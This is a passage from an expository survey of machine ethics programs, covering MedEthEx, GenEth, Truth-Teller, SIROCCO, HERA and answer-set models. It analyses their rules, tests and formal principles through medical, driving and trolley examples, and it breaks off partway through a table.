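In variant A, with the illustrative scores used earlier, accepting the refusal differs from trying again by −2 on harm, −2 on benefit and +3 on autonomy. These differences satisfy clause 1, so accepting is preferable. Trying again differs from accepting by +2, +2 and −3, and it fails every clause because of the −3 on autonomy. MedEthEx therefore recommends that the nurse accept the refusal.

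In variant B, the autonomy difference falls to +2. Accepting fails clause 1 on autonomy, clauses 2 and 3 on harm, and clause 4 on benefit. Trying again has differences of +2, +2 and −2, which satisfy clause 3, so MedEthEx tells the nurse to try again. MedEthEx therefore passes this test, which a weighted sum could pass only by giving the wrong answer in the dying patient's case.

The pass is less impressive than it looks, because the differences in B are exactly those of the cancer patient, so an ethicist had already given MedEthEx the answer. Variant A is new to it, but the autonomy score alone decides it. A fully autonomous refusal always puts accepting 3 points ahead on autonomy, and no clause allows an action that is 3 points behind to win. The Andersons started from duties that weightier duties can override, but within this dilemma the learned rule makes respect for a fully autonomous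 refusal absolute. Medical ethics supports that result for competent adults, but it means the nurse in effect decides the case when she tells the program that the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three degrees of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. In the nine where the refusal is fully autonomous, the answer is to accept it. For the other nine, the rule's answer is to accept the refusal in two cases and to try again in seven.

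Harm and benefit never favor opposite actions in the 18 cases, because the treatment carries no risk of its own. Real treatments usually carry some. Suppose that, out of irrational fear, a patient refuses an operation that would greatly improve his life but probably also do him some harm. Accepting his refusal scores +1 on harm, −2 on benefit and +1 on autonomy, and trying again to persuade him scores −1, +2 and −1. The rule then ranks each action above the other. Accepting is preferable by clause 3 because it is 2 points ahead on harm, and trying again is preferable by clause 4 because it is 4 points ahead on benefit.

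This also weakens Anderson and colleagues' claim that the rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. They argue this because, under the rule, slight harm is enough to justify trying again but a slight loss of benefit is not. But the training cases never set the two duties against each other, and the only patient facing slight harm, the one with cancer, would also lose some benefit.

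### EthEl, GenEth and a robot that ranks its actions

The Andersons then extended the method beyond giving advice. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes EthEl as an eldercare system that mainly reminds a patient to take her medication, while taking ethical duties into account. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) discusses in detail one of the Andersons' cases from this setting, in which a patient declines a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. The system can notify an overseer or leave him alone, and the Andersons hold that it should leave him alone. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich stayed with clinical advice, developing an algorithm for a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

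Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth as a general tool for analysing dilemmas. MedEthEx has a fixed list of duties, whereas GenEth starts with none and builds its list in dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case, names the morally relevant features, estimates the degree to which each action has them and says which action is right. From this verdict, GenEth infers whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise each feature.

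The main example for GenEth is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take control. From this case GenEth learns only that respecting the driver's autonomy makes an action preferable. In the second case, she drifts in and out of her lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The first rule gives the wrong answer here, so GenEth adds a clause about staying in lane. In the third case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist has to introduce two more features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

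GenEth also detects contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then either add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This partly answers the complaint that a list of numbers cannot separate a patient who refuses out of fear from one whose relatives are pressing him. Once an ethicist judges that the nurse should reassure the first patient but speak to the second alone, GenEth will require a feature that tells them apart, which MedEthEx could not do. But GenEth detects a missing distinction only after somebody enters a pair of cases that needs it.

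A robot can use the learned rule to choose its next action. It compares the possible actions in pairs, sorts them by preference and performs the top one. Dennis and Fisher report that the Andersons and a colleague connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots, in which the robot chose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. The robot could also explain a choice by stating how two actions compared on each feature and citing the rule. Anderson and Anderson add that one can trace each clause back to the cases behind it. Unlike with W.D.'s weights, a user who asks why a clause exists can therefore at least see which verdicts produced it.

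Sorting works only if the comparisons are consistent, and a rule that fits its training cases can still produce inconsistent ones. The rule that GenEth learned from six driving cases makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and also if it does better at preventing a collision. If a driver is heading straight for an object in her lane and the lane beside her is empty, the rule makes swerving preferable to staying because it prevents the collision, and staying preferable to swerving because it keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would face, and expect more cases to refine the rule. An ethicist who noticed this contradiction could easily repair it, but it might go unnoticed until the car is on the road.

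### The test against other ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by comparing its answers to 28 questions with those of five ethicists. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched GenEth's. All five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

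One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so they agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Guessing between two actions would produce agreement about half the time, so this is a good result for such a small test. But 60 per cent of the questions came from GenEth's own training cases. On those, the program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned, so agreement shows only that other ethicists tend to share them. The remaining 40 per cent, about eleven questions, test whether the rules extend to new cases.

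The ethicists disagreed with GenEth most about refused treatments. This is awkward for the hospital's designer, and surprising, because the Andersons chose medicine for MedEthEx partly because they believed biomedical ethicists agree more than other ethicists. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to operate in such a sensitive domain, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous systems. Their reply may reassure someone building a medication reminder, but it is less reassuring to a nurse who wants advice about a refusal.

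They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the morally relevant features. It probably would, but in a hospital nobody describes the situation in advance, and identifying those features is a large part of the problem.

### What the rule guarantees and what the scores decide

Once MedEthEx has the scores, its reasoning is easy to trust. It applies resolution, a standard method of theorem proving, to a rule that requires at most a dozen comparisons of whole numbers for each direction. It can therefore be sound and complete with respect to that rule, and it needs no time limit. The learning procedure also guarantees that the rule fits all the training cases.

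More than one rule can fit the training cases. If clause 3 also required a difference of at least 1 on benefit, the rule would still cover all four positive cases and no negative one. However, for a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who faces some harm but no loss in quality of life, MedEthEx recommends trying again, while the altered rule gives no verdict. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions of the cases are possible and that their program favours clauses with few conditions. They call some of the rule's coverage speculative and would revise the rule if a counterexample turned up. This is reasonable as a research method, but a nurse who receives the advice cannot tell whether it rests on an ethicist's verdict or on the program's bias toward short clauses.

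A more serious objection is that people make most of the moral judgments when they assign the scores. The patient in variant B might fear the antibiotic because his sister had a severe allergic reaction to it. If the nurse thinks this fear is reasonable, she will regard his refusal as fully autonomous and the program will recommend accepting it. If she thinks it irrational, the program will recommend trying again. The hard question is whether the fear is reasonable, and the four clauses don't help her answer it. The program's questions may help, but that help comes from the ethicists who wrote them. Anderson and Anderson also separate scoring from applying the rules, since they leave finding a feature's current value to other parts of a system.

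Hooker and Kim attack the treatment of autonomy more directly. In their example, a company could please the media and raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the testimony, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They assume that the program adds benefits to violations, which the learned rule does not do. Under MedEthEx's clauses, no amount of benefit can make up for a deficit of 3 on autonomy. The example is still difficult to score, because the Andersons combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single score for each duty, and someone has to decide what score ten thousand small gains deserve.

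Hooker and Kim also reject ethicists' verdicts as a foundation. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and they doubt that professional ethicists are much more reliable. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists act according to their own beliefs.

The Andersons answer both worries by appealing to consensus. They train their programs only on cases where ethicists agree about the relevant features and the right action, and hold that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect agreement to be common because people agree more easily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that critics wrongly picture every dilemma as one of life and death. Where ethicists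 do disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much each should count. Hooker and Kim object that doing nothing is also a choice, so a machine in the middle of a situation cannot always abstain.

The appeal to consensus is strongest for tasks like reminding patients about medicine, where the choices are few and similar cases recur. It does not answer the objection about scoring, because ethicists can agree that a nurse should challenge an irrational refusal and still disagree about whether a particular patient's refusal is irrational. An advisory system can leave that judgement to the nurse, but a robot that acts alone has to get its scores from sensors and from estimates its programmers chose.

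### Profile of MedEthEx and GenEth

- Ethical theory: prima facie duties by name; in code, minimum differences between duty scores, which make respect for a fully autonomous refusal absolute in MedEthEx.
- Domain: refused treatments for MedEthEx; any domain for which ethicists supply cases for GenEth.
- Role: MedEthEx advises; GenEth helps ethicists to formulate rules, which can then select a robot's actions.
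- Knowledge representation: lists of whole numbers for actions and cases, and logical clauses for the rule; GenEth can add features and widen its scales.
- Reasoning: inductive logic programming to learn the rule, which fits every training case, and mechanical comparison to apply it; no guarantee that the rule is right, or even free of contradiction, on new cases.

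## Reasoning from precedents: Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

MedEthEx no longer needs its training cases once it has learned a rule, whereas a case-based reasoning program keeps its cases. It finds those that resemble a new problem and uses them to analyse it, much as lawyers argue from earlier judgments. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, built two such programs for ethics. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about telling the truth. SIROCCO takes one problem in engineering ethics and retrieves past cases and provisions of the engineers' code that may be relevant to it.

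According to *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction. MedEthEx can use deduction only because people have already turned the patient's situation into scores.

Some medical ethicists had meanwhile revived casuistry, which settles moral problems by comparing them with other cases. In Carson Strong's procedure, one first lists the relevant principles and duties, the options, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. One then finds a paradigm for each option, a case in which that option would be justified, and asks which paradigm is closest to the present case. A nurse whose patient refuses a drug might compare the patient with a calm, well-informed man who refuses it and with a man who refuses it while confused by a high fever. Strong's procedure is close to particularism, though it still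 starts from principles. Truth-Teller automates only the kind of comparison used in the last step.

### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) work through an example with two dilemmas. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to keep quiet.

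Someone must first enter each of these stories into Truth-Teller by hand, as a network that contains the decision-maker, the person who would hear the truth, anyone else affected, the relationships between them, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. The program groups about 80 types of relationship under broader headings such as high trust or authority. It also has a hierarchy of reasons, with fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. An action can have both selfish and noble reasons. Victor's reasons for telling the truth include his client's right to know about his inexperience and the goodwill he may earn by being frank. His reasons for silence are money and professional status.

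The program then works in four phases. In the first, it aligns the two networks by pairing similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to information, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ in detail but both fall under fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

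The second phase labels each reason by how critical its consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on at least one of the other labels and worse on none. The two fairness reasons are equally critical, altruistic and principled, but a lawyer owes his client more trust and duty than a coach owes the opposing teams, so fairness is a stronger reason for Victor.

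As written, this definition allows each of two reasons to be stronger than the other. One may have more critical consequences but be neither altruistic nor principled, while the other is both. Truth-Teller may avoid this contradiction in practice, because it can treat dilemmas with very different stakes as incomparable.

In the third phase, the program classifies the comparison as one of five kinds and selects material to suit it. The two dilemmas may share reasons on both sides, share reasons for only one option, share no reasons, resemble each other because both have critical stakes, or be incomparable because only one does. The fourth phase turns the selected material into English.

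Victor and Terry share reasons for and against telling the truth. Truth-Teller prints these similarities, then gives arguments that each has the stronger basis for telling the truth. For Victor, it cites his duty to his client. For Terry, it cites the example he would set for children, the probably small gain to his team from his silence, and the fact that his reasons for honesty are all principled and altruistic, whereas Victor also hopes to earn goodwill. The last argument is odd, because adding a selfish reason for honesty to a client's right to know hardly weakens the case for telling him.

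Truth-Teller's output changes when it compares Victor with Josh. A wanted murderer has asked Josh for the address of the murderer's former wife. The text begins with the threat to her life, describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare, and lists Victor's reasons as far less critical. It does not argue that either man has the better case for honesty.

### What five ethicists made of the comparisons

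McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, ignoring clumsy wording. In the first experiment, the ethicists graded twenty comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, one each. They knew that the set included both human and computer texts, but not which were which or how many of each. In the second experiment, they graded a set of five more comparisons, each between Victor's case and a different one. The table shows mean grades on a scale from 1 to 10.

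| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, twenty random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, five comparisons with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

"Completeness" here means that a comparison is comprehensive and deep, which is unrelated to logical completeness.

One human text came first on all three measures, with grades of about 9. The other human text averaged roughly 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's twenty texts beat it on every measure. This is respectable for a 1995 program, but two human texts are too few to establish a human baseline, and the human texts did not compare the same pairs of cases as the program's. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both limits and claim only that the program is somewhat successful. They also suspect that grades rose in the second experiment partly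 because a series of comparisons with one case made the program's task easier to recognise. One of the five graders was Strong, who was presumably well disposed to the method.

In their written comments, several ethicists noted that Truth-Teller never works out what would follow if the facts were different, which is a large part of how people reason about cases. The ethicists also tended to question its more abstract pairings. One doubted, for example, that "producing benefit" was an interesting link between professional status and financial gain.

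### SIROCCO: from an engineer's problem to the board's opinions

Truth-Teller is of little use to someone who doesn't know which earlier case to compare their problem with. SIROCCO searches for relevant cases in an existing archive, the opinions of the Board of Ethical Review. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States created the board in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board consists of seven licensed engineers, and its collection now holds more than 650 opinions.

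McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, explains why the opinions are useful to a program. A principle such as "protect the public" is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define by conditions that a program could check against the facts. But when experts justify a decision, they often link the principle to particular facts, such as an engineer's failure to report a known crack in a bridge. Over many decisions, these links define the principle by its instances, which McLaren calls an extensional definition. SIROCCO stores the links along with the cases.

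The following case is invented. It combines the duty to the public with the duty to be a client's faithful agent. The board's index entry for a real case, Case 22-10 on lawn irrigation, also lists both duties.

1. A building's owner hires an engineer to inspect it.
2. The engineer discovers a defect that endangers the tenants.
3. The owner tells her to keep the finding confidential.
4. She informs neither the tenants nor the city.

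To enter the case, someone has to translate the story into SIROCCO's restricted language by choosing a standard event for each step and recording their order. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to help ordinary users do this and to keep their transcriptions reasonably consistent. The program first looks for stored cases with similar events, then compares the best candidates more closely. Suppose the archive contains an opinion about an engineer who found a hazard and stayed silent at a client's request, and the board linked its provision on public safety to those two facts. SIROCCO should retrieve both the opinion and the provision. It should also retrieve the provision on confidentiality if another opinion links that provision to a client's request for secrecy. The engineer using the program gets a list of possibly relevant material, but she still has to read the opinions and decide what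 to do.

The order of events can matter morally. If she had told the city about the defect before the owner asked for secrecy, she would not have defied his request. An unordered list of the same events cannot express this difference.

McLaren tested the value of the stored links by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked them (an ablation experiment) and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO was better than both at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. McLaren and Ashley (2000) had already reported that the links made retrieval more accurate than competing approaches without them. These results are good evidence that the links carry useful information, but weaker evidence about how SIROCCO would compare with today's search software, which can match passages by meaning even when they share few words.

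McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, report that recording the order of events did not improve SIROCCO's retrieval of relevant provisions and cases, though they still expect the approach to be useful for legal narratives. This may be because the events alone are usually enough to show that an opinion is worth reading, while their order matters more for deciding whether somebody broke a rule, which SIROCCO leaves to its user. A more expressive representation may therefore add little if the program's task does not depend on the extra distinctions.

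### What changes when a program gives no verdict

*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a later version of the overview, opens by asking how machines could support or even replace people in ethical reasoning. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO only support them. McLaren also planned to base an ethics tutor on one of the programs, where arguments on both sides may help a student more than an answer would.

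Neither program gives a verdict, so one can assess the soundness only of Truth-Teller's comparisons and SIROCCO's retrievals. Truth-Teller's statement that fairness is a stronger reason for Victor is sound if it follows from the stored networks and the definition of "stronger". SIROCCO's claims are harder to check in this way. One can verify that a retrieved case contains the matched events, but its relevance is a prediction, and only a test against human judgement can show how often such predictions are right.

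Conflicting material also causes less trouble in SIROCCO than contradictory rules do in a theorem prover, because SIROCCO can list one opinion that favours confidentiality and another that favours disclosure. Missing a relevant opinion is a more serious error than retrieving an irrelevant one. An irrelevant opinion wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, but she can't tell when the program has missed an opinion that would have changed her mind.

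### Why the nurse cannot use SIROCCO

The nurse with the refusal case could not use SIROCCO without added terms, because its language is for engineering ethics. Somebody would have to add terms for refusing treatment, understanding a risk and acting out of fear. Without a term for fear, variants A and B would produce the same entry.

New vocabulary would not be enough, because every stored opinion concerns engineers and every provision comes from their code. The closest match might be a case in which a client rejects an engineer's safety warning, and the opinion could well support overriding the client because his decision endangers other people. But the patient mainly endangers himself, which is why medical ethics gives his refusal so much weight. A correctly retrieved precedent would then mislead the nurse in variant A.

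A medical version of SIROCCO could use the same search method, but it would need its own archive of decided cases in which patients refused treatment, with explanations that link respect for autonomy to particular facts about patients. Each case-based system is therefore tied to its domain, even though the reasoning method is general. The tie is closer than in MedEthEx, whose three duties also apply to other medical decisions.

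Truth-Teller's method might suit the nurse better if someone replaced its actions and reasons with medical ones. The program could then compare cases A and B and report that respect for the patient's choice is a stronger reason in A, where he has thought his refusal through, but it would not recommend an action for either patient.

### Are precedents out of date?

Research has largely moved away from reasoning from precedents. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still include case-based reasoning in their classification of methods. But their table of sources for moral guidance lists three papers that take examples from experts, one of them by McLaren and Ashley, and nine that survey the general public. Zhong, Song and colleagues do not claim to cover everything, so the counts are only a rough guide.

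People had to transcribe every case for Truth-Teller and SIROCCO by hand, using only the terms in the system's vocabulary. A language model can read the engineer's account as she wrote it, including details that the vocabulary has no terms for. Building SIROCCO's case entry and archive search the same way would be hard to justify now.

The opinions themselves are harder to replace. An engineer who refuses to keep a defect secret can cite a numbered opinion in which a professional body applied a published code to similar facts, and her employer can look it up and argue that the facts differ. A trained model's answer lacks that authority, even if it is correct. If the model cites the opinion, the authority comes from the opinion, which the model has retrieved as SIROCCO would.

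Precedents need to be kept up to date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code, the law and regulations have changed. Somebody can mark or remove an outdated opinion in an archive, but it is much harder to tell whether that opinion still affects the answers of a model that learned from the whole collection.

### Profile of Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

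- Ethical theory: case-by-case judgement, guided by general principles; neither program ranks the principles or applies them to reach a verdict.
- Domain: dilemmas about telling the truth for Truth-Teller; professional engineering for SIROCCO.
- Role: both advise, Truth-Teller by comparing two cases and SIROCCO by finding relevant opinions and provisions.
- Knowledge representation: networks of people, relationships, actions and reasons in Truth-Teller; ordered events in a restricted language in SIROCCO, with links from provisions to facts.
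- Reasoning: alignment and labelling of reasons in Truth-Teller; staged retrieval in SIROCCO, with tests of its accuracy but no guarantee that it finds every relevant case.

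## Several ethical theories in one formal model: HERA and answer set programs

MedEthEx applies a single moral standard, and SIROCCO leaves the verdict to its user. A hospital's ethics committee might instead want a program to show what a utilitarian and a believer in double effect would each advise about a patient, and which fact they disagree over. Such a program needs a description of the case that every theory can use, with the theories stored separately. A group in Freiburg and Denmark built one such system, called HERA, and a group around the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia in Paris built another.

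### HERA's causal models

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots. The paper gives three reasons for including several ethical principles. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, a robot can express doubt or ask for help when the principles conflict, and builders can give different robots different moral outlooks.

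HERA stores each case as a causal agency model, which contains:

- the available actions, of which the agent performs exactly one;
- the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false;
- an equation for each consequence, stating what makes it true;
- the agent's intentions for each action;
- a utility, which is a whole number, for actions and for consequences that occur or fail to occur.

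The equations cannot be circular, so the program can start from the chosen action and calculate each consequence in turn. The model has no separate place for background facts, such as a patient's fear, but a modeller can represent such a fact as an extra variable with a fixed value and no utility.

In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot tries to get the unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief, which motivates him to exercise, and exercising makes him healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1, health +5 and ill health −5, and the robot intends only his health.

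HERA finds causes with a "but-for" test. One event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To test Mr Smith's false belief, the program switches it off and recalculates. Without the belief, he does not exercise and stays unhealthy, so the belief was a cause of his good health.

### Three principles as formulas

HERA stores each ethical principle as a formula for a model checker. In the utilitarian formula, w is the option under test, v is any available option, and U adds up the utilities of everything that occurs or fails to occur under an option:

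U(w) ≥ U(v) for every v

The Pareto principle avoids adding. Let Good(w) be the set of consequences of w with positive utility and Bad(w) the set with negative utility, and let ⊆ mean "is contained in". Option w dominates option v if

Good(v) ⊆ Good(w) and Bad(w) ⊆ Bad(v)

and the options differ in at least one of these sets. The principle permits every option that no other option dominates. It depends only on whether a utility is positive or negative, so a thousand deaths and a headache count alike.

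The principle of double effect permits an action a if five conditions hold. Here c and d are consequences that a causes, u is utility, I(c) means the agent intends c, and c ⇝ d means c is a but-for cause of d.

1. u(a) ≥ 0: the act itself is good or neutral.
2. If I(c), then u(c) ≥ 0: the agent intends nothing bad.
3. For at least one c, I(c) and u(c) > 0: the agent intends something good.
4. There is no c ⇝ d with u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0: nothing bad is a means to something good.
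5. The utilities of all the consequences that a causes add up to more than 0.

The utilitarian formula permits only the lie to Mr Smith, which scores 4, while the other option scores −5. The Pareto principle permits both options because each avoids something bad that the other causes. Double effect forbids the lie under condition 4 because Mr Smith's false belief is a means to his health. The model checker also reports which conditions an action violates, and IMMANUEL, the group's prototype robot, uses these violations to explain its verdict aloud.

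Another example shows how much depends on the definition of a cause. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and throwing the heaviest man overboard would save the other three. All three principles permit this. He would drown anyway, so under the but-for test throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death, and his death therefore doesn't count against the action under double effect. Some people would accept that reasoning, but many would say that whoever threw him overboard killed him. Lindner and colleagues set aside more elaborate definitions of causation as unnecessary for their purposes, but the choice of definition may well decide the verdict in this case.

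### The refusal case as a causal model

The following model is an illustration, not one of HERA's published examples. The nurse either tries again or accepts the refusal. Consequences are simply true or false, so the model assumes that trying again works:

takes the drug = nurse tries again

cured = takes the drug

A cure has a utility of +2 and staying ill has a utility of −2, and the nurse who tries again intends the cure. The utilitarian and Pareto principles permit only trying again, and the principle of double effect also permits it. But the model doesn't include the patient's reason for refusing, so the verdicts are the same for variants A and B.

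To separate the variants, the modeller has to add a background fact, "the refusal is autonomous", which is true in A and false in B, and a bad consequence that depends on it:

pressure on a settled choice = nurse tries again and the refusal is autonomous

She must then decide how bad this pressure is, and whether it is a side effect or the means by which the nurse gets the patient to take the drug. If it is the means, she also changes the first equation so that the patient in A takes the drug only because of the pressure.

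| Model | Utilitarian permits | Pareto permits | Double effect, on trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant B | try again | try again | permits |
| Variant A, pressure −1, side effect | try again | either | permits |
| Variant A, pressure −5, side effect | accept | either | forbids |
| Variant A, pressure −1, means | try again | either | forbids |

Under the utilitarian formula, the nurse should accept the refusal in A only if the pressure is worse than −4. The Pareto principle gives different results for the variants whatever value the pressure has, but in A it permits either choice. Double effect can forbid trying again even when the pressure is a minor evil, provided that the pressure produces the cure. The modeller has to decide before the program starts whether a man who changes his mind has been worn down or convinced, which is difficult to judge in a real conversation.

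Accepting the refusal raises another difficulty, because HERA treats refraining as an action that causes nothing. Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as not applicable to refraining in their results table, but also call refraining permissible in the text. Applied literally, the formulas would forbid refraining, because conditions 3 and 5 require a good consequence. The modeller could give acceptance a good consequence, such as respect for the patient's choice, but she would be making another moral judgement.

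### Uncertain values and human reactions

HERA can also represent uncertainty about utilities by assigning probabilities to several models of the same case. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that doesn't know whether people consider cakes and deaths good or bad. It starts with four models, one for each combination, each with a probability of 0.25. The robot assumes that people praise something with a probability of 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 otherwise, and that they condemn something with the same probabilities if it is bad or not. After it has seen someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it assigns a probability of 0.64 to the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad. Its belief that the utilitarian principle permits baking rises to 0.8.

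The praise alone would not have changed that figure, because a utilitarian also has to know that killing is not better than baking. Under double effect, the praise is enough to raise the robot's belief that baking is permissible from 0.5 to 0.8.

The group also studied how people respond to such robots. In a 2018 pilot study by Lindner and Hanna Stellmach, summarised in *Felix Lindner Publications*, 80 participants watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. The robot sounded either certain or uncertain. Participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same action, but their general impression of the robot did not change significantly. This is a problem for one of HERA's claimed advantages, the ability to signal doubt when principles disagree, though watching a video is a weak substitute for interacting with a robot in person.

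Two other studies used live conversation. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had participants discuss with IMMANUEL whether a particular lie was permissible. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took, and finally asked for a justification. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner had a humanoid robot ask 30 people how much blame other robots deserved for their choices in moral dilemmas. Lindner and colleagues conclude from the early experiments that talking to the robot can make some people more aware of their own moral views. That would be useful in training nurses, but it doesn't show that the robot's verdicts are right.

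### From single actions to whole plans

A utilitarian program that judged each step of a treatment alone would forbid a painful biopsy, even if a cure required it. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extends the approach to sequences of actions. Its models add preconditions for each action and events that happen by themselves at fixed times, and they use the plan's goal in place of the agent's intentions. The program calculates utility from the final state alone, so the pain would count only if the modeller added a lasting fact to record it.

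They test six principles on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

| Principle | Pull the switch | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no intrinsically bad act | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
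| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For deontology, the program only has to read through the plan once to look for a bad act. Asimov's law is as hard to check as utilitarianism because it, too, requires comparing the plan with alternatives. It also forbids doing nothing in both cases, because someone dies whom another plan would have saved. The bystander therefore has no permissible plan.

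The middle group is surprisingly hard, given that these principles ignore alternative plans except for cut-down versions of the plan itself. It is hard because causes can combine. Suppose somebody switches on a lamp and lights a candle to see an object. Removing either light changes nothing, because the other still lights the room, and only removing both shows that light was the means. The program may therefore have to test every subset of the steps, and each added step doubles the number of subsets. Lindner and colleagues point out that earlier work on the ethics of plans overlooked this.

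*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* uses results like these, along with others about logic and learning, to conclude that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is convincing if perfection means answering every possible case exactly. But a hospital plan with six steps has only 64 subsets, which a computer can check immediately.

Lindner and colleagues also use the shared formal language to prove how the principles relate. Every plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies do-no-harm. However, a plan that satisfies do-no-harm can still use harm as a means. In their example, the harm would occur whatever the agent did, so her plan does not cause it, yet the plan reaches its goal only because the harm is one of its effects.

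### Answer set programs: time, causes and defaults

Ganascia started from the idea that moral rules have exceptions. In 2007 he modelled a dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant about a case much like Josh's in Truth-Teller. Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer looking for his victim. Constant replied that morality contains many principles and one should apply whichever best suits the situation. In a non-monotonic logic, a programmer can make "lying is wrong" a default that a more specific fact cancels.

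Answer set programming is a form of logic programming suited to such defaults. The programmer writes rules, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules don't support. The programmer writes a default by including in a rule the condition that something does not follow.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use answer set programming to build a model with four separate modules. The action module simulates what happens after each choice, and the causal module works out which events led to which. Neither of these contains any ethics. The module of the good evaluates the events, and the module of the right decides which actions are permissible.

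The action module uses the event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about change. An event can start or end a fluent, which is a fact that can change over time, and most fluents persist until an event ends them. For example, if a doctor explains the risks at time 0, "the patient understands" may hold from time 1 until a fever confuses him, and the programmer need not state that it holds at times 2 and 3. Some events happen automatically once their preconditions hold, as when an untreated infection spreads.

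Berreby and colleagues criticise earlier programs in which the programmer labelled an action as, for example, intentional killing, because this left nothing for the machine to infer. Their earlier paper, *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), developed the event calculus and causal parts and tested them on the trolley problem and double effect.

### One scenario, eight standards

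In their main example, a doctor must choose among three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The remaining patients are unchanged. Thirty of Gamma's cures, however, depend on organs from the thirty patients it kills. The module of the good counts each cure as +1 and each death as −1, which gives totals of −5, +5 and +20. Only the module of the right differs between the rows:

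| Standard of the right | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Least bad worst consequence | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
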